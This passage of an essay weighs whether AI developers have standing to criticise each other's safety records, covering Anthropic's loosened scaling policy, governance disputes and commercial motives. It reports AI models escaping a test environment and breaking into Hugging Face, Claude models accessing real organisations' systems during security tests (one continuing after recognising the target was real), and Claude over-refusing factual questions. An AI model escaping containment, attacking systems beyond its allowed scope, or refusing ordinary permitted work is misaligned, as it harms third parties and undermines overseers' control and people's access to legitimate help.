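The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run, with permission, on the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

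Neither company could object that the other had no standing to criticise it, since each had invited the criticism and was offering its own in return. The arrangement resembles the nuclear operators' visits to each other's plants, except that the findings were public. But the testers had the same reason as those operators to be gentle. The tests covered only the models' behaviour, so they could not show whether either company would delay a profitable release if its own staff found something alarming.

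### A promise loosened because of competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of measures it will take whatever others do and one of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments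 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the argument. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic still undertakes to delay a highly capable model in two cases:

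- It has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions do not yet match theirs.

It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

If Anthropic's rivals would have carried on without it, then it did nothing wrong by dropping a promise that would have achieved little. Scott Alexander lends this argument some support in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, where he guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent. But OpenAI, Google and xAI can make the same argument, so Anthropic cannot rely on it and also condemn them for refusing to stop alone. It can still criticise them for not doing things that a company can do alone without much sacrifice,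 such as publishing its test results.

Anthropic might answer that its case is different because it is more careful, so the world loses more if it drops out. That could be true, but its rivals can say the same about themselves. Speaking to Murgia, a former Anthropic researcher described the attitude as "Hubris. Fear that the next guy will do it even worse." A company that justifies its speed this way, whether Anthropic or OpenAI, has a motive to judge its rivals harshly, because the justification depends on their being worse.

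If the argument is unsound, and a responsible company would have kept the promise, then the change is a fault that Anthropic has actually shown. On Isserow's account a resolution is enough, and the company has written that it cannot commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If a rival later releases a model without adequate safeguards because it fears being overtaken, Anthropic would be in a poor position to express indignation, even on the Asymmetry View.

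The effect on criticism that Anthropic made before 2026 is harder to judge. If it said then that a rival's safeguards were weak, dropping its own promise does not change whether that was true. Whether it had standing to say so depends on how committed it was at the time. It may have been fully committed and later changed its mind, in which case it had standing when it spoke. Or it may never have been committed enough to keep the promise once doing so became burdensome. Anthropic dropped the promise before the feared situation arose, which is some evidence for the second possibility. Evidence for the first is that it introduced stricter safeguards under the policy in May 2025, and that it announced the change openly when it could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Anyone who faulted other developers for lacking a firm promise to pause,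 and held up Anthropic's as the better example, clearly has to withdraw the comparison.

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, the Trump administration cut ties with the company. Within hours, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon and said it had negotiated its own safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that in a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and the public statements of its chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies".

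OpenAI could have pointed to the policy that Anthropic had just loosened. Whether that would have been a fair retort depends on how one describes the value at stake, the same difficulty that Isserow's examples raise. If the value is keeping safety commitments even when doing so hurts the company, Anthropic's record was mixed. If it is limiting military uses of AI, Anthropic had just held to its limits despite serious harm to itself, and was better placed to complain than almost anyone. The narrower description fits better, since the memo was about the military deal. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone, which leaves open whether he was entitled to blame OpenAI. Fortune also reports that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position, so blaming the whole company would have meant blaming some of Anthropic's allies.

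### Whether an untested company may criticise

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that Anthropic's governance had not been tested as OpenAI's had. OpenAI's best-known test came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic has had no comparable public crisis. Achiam's remark is therefore a claim about a company's circumstantial luck.

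The remark is a sound warning against overconfidence. Anthropic's board has never had to stand up to its chief executive, investors and staff all at once, so nobody can tell from its history whether it would hold firm. But the remark answers people at Anthropic who criticise OpenAI's governance only if Anthropic would have done no better, and if that would remove its standing to criticise. The first claim does not follow from the board's never having been tested, and the second is the Symmetry View.

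Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company chose its structure rather than getting it by luck. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board. If the founders designed this to prevent a crisis like OpenAI's, they resemble Hanna's Jimmy, who takes a different road to avoid temptation. One can partly check this reply by reading the rules. Under the July 2026 policy, the trust may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy itself. On paper, then, the trust has more power over who checks the company's safety claims than over what the company promises.

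They can also reply that Anthropic has faced other tests. It stood firm against the Pentagon, but it loosened its scaling policy under pressure from competitors. These cases are mixed evidence of how the company behaves when keeping a principle would hurt it. Neither shows whether the board would overrule the chief executive, so they don't refute a narrow version of Achiam's claim.

Having been tested counts in a company's favour only if it did well. People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board made a bad decision in 2023 or a good one that it could not enforce. Either way, people who lived through those events probably know more than Anthropic's staff about how such governance arrangements fail. Their experience makes their advice worth seeking, but it does not justify a higher opinion of how OpenAI was governed.

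### What rivals said after OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several people at other AI companies responded without blaming anyone. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of its competitor Thinking Machines, asked OpenAI to release a detailed transcript. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said that the entire industry should prepare for more such incidents. People can ask for facts or give a warning even if they have had similar failures themselves.

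Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went further and began to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commends OpenAI for publishing its report, but calls Anthropic's incidents "otherwise quite different". Anthropic found them itself. Its models used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had to break out. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real.

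Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) also describes key differences between the two cases. Anthropic's account contains others that its closing list omits. Its earliest incident dated from April, so the company had missed it for about three months, while OpenAI's staff were unaware of theirs for several days. Leaving a connection open is also a more elementary mistake than relying on a barrier with an unknown flaw. And one Claude model carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real system. The two companies' faults overlap a good deal, and which was worse depends on whether one judges the models or the precautions around them.

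Timing affects a developer's standing to criticise a rival. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangers, called for industry-wide safety standards on 23 July, the day before Anthropic found its own incidents. If he had condemned OpenAI for failing to contain its models, he would have had to withdraw the condemnation within days, but his call for standards needed no correction because they would bind Anthropic too. Until that week, Anthropic's record looked clean only because nobody had searched it. Any developer that has not searched its test records is in the same position, and Anthropic urged the others to search theirs.

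People who find they share a fault with others do not always become humbler. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (October 2026), thezvi credits Anthropic with more effort on safety culture than other developers, but describes staff there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This is one blogger's impression from conversations. If it is accurate, Reis-Dennis would probably call the attitude conceit rather than hypocrisy.

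NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers later found further incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. If the researchers are right, OpenAI deserves less credit for the disclosure that Anthropic praised.

### Commercial motive

Almost everyone who commented on the incident had a commercial interest in it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within a week, dozens of companies led by the chip maker Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop open-source security tools. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign.

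Hugging Face's case shows that a critic's motive is separate from its standing to criticise. As the victim, the company had every right to complain. It also makes its money from a community that favours open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a conclusion that suited that business. Safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", he said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Alexander thinks the company exaggerated the part an open model played in its defence, since the model only analysed the attack afterwards. He adds that OpenAI had an equally obvious interest in how people told the story.

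Developers who warn about AI in general face the same suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the two companies stand to gain. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many such views are sincere, but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight competitors and should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London also sees both real concern about safety and commercial anxiety.

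When a critic has mixed motives, readers have reason to consider what he has left out and whom he has chosen to criticise. His motives matter little when readers can check the claim themselves, as they could with Grok 4's missing system card, but they matter more for Anthropic's comparison of the July incidents, because outsiders have seen few of the transcripts. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review would be worth more than either company's assurance of good motives.

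### Critics outside the race

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and has no AI model to sell, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Nolan reports that the Summer 2025 edition found no major company adequately prepared for the dangers of advanced AI, though OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI received a D. These grades are consistent with what Marks had said about Grok 4 that month, which was that xAI was worse than the other developers but that they had problems too.

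The institute has never had to choose between a safety test and a release date. On the Asymmetry View, this does not weaken its standing to blame developers. On the Symmetry View, it might lack that standing if it would have cut the same corners, but its grades judge developers against a published standard and would be just as accurate if the graders were weak-willed. The graders' inexperience is a problem because someone who has never tried to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may underestimate how ambiguous the evidence is, and so mistake an honest difficulty for evasion. The institute can reduce this risk by consulting people who have done the work and by letting companies respond before it publishes. Like other campaigning groups, it needs donors and attention, but it does not gain customers when a developer gets a low grade.

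Outsiders can also complain that the developers are putting them at risk. Common Dreams quotes David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, who refused to praise OpenAI for its disclosure and said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk". If he is right about the danger, replying that he would have done the same in OpenAI's place would be as weak as telling the traveller left waiting at the airport that she might have forgotten to come too.

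Former employees have some of the strengths of both groups. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that both were "gambling with our lives". He knows the pressure from inside, so neither company can easily tell him that he does not understand it. Both could say that he helped build what he now condemns. But he has stopped, at some personal sacrifice, and Yaure's version of the complicity condition requires that kind of effort to put things right.

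Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for slower development and said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, report incidents and track its safety practices, whether or not others did the same. Altman said OpenAI would follow. Murgia notes that both companies still intended to train new models. But the evaluators would see directly the pressures that outside critics have to imagine, and they would have no competing model to promote.
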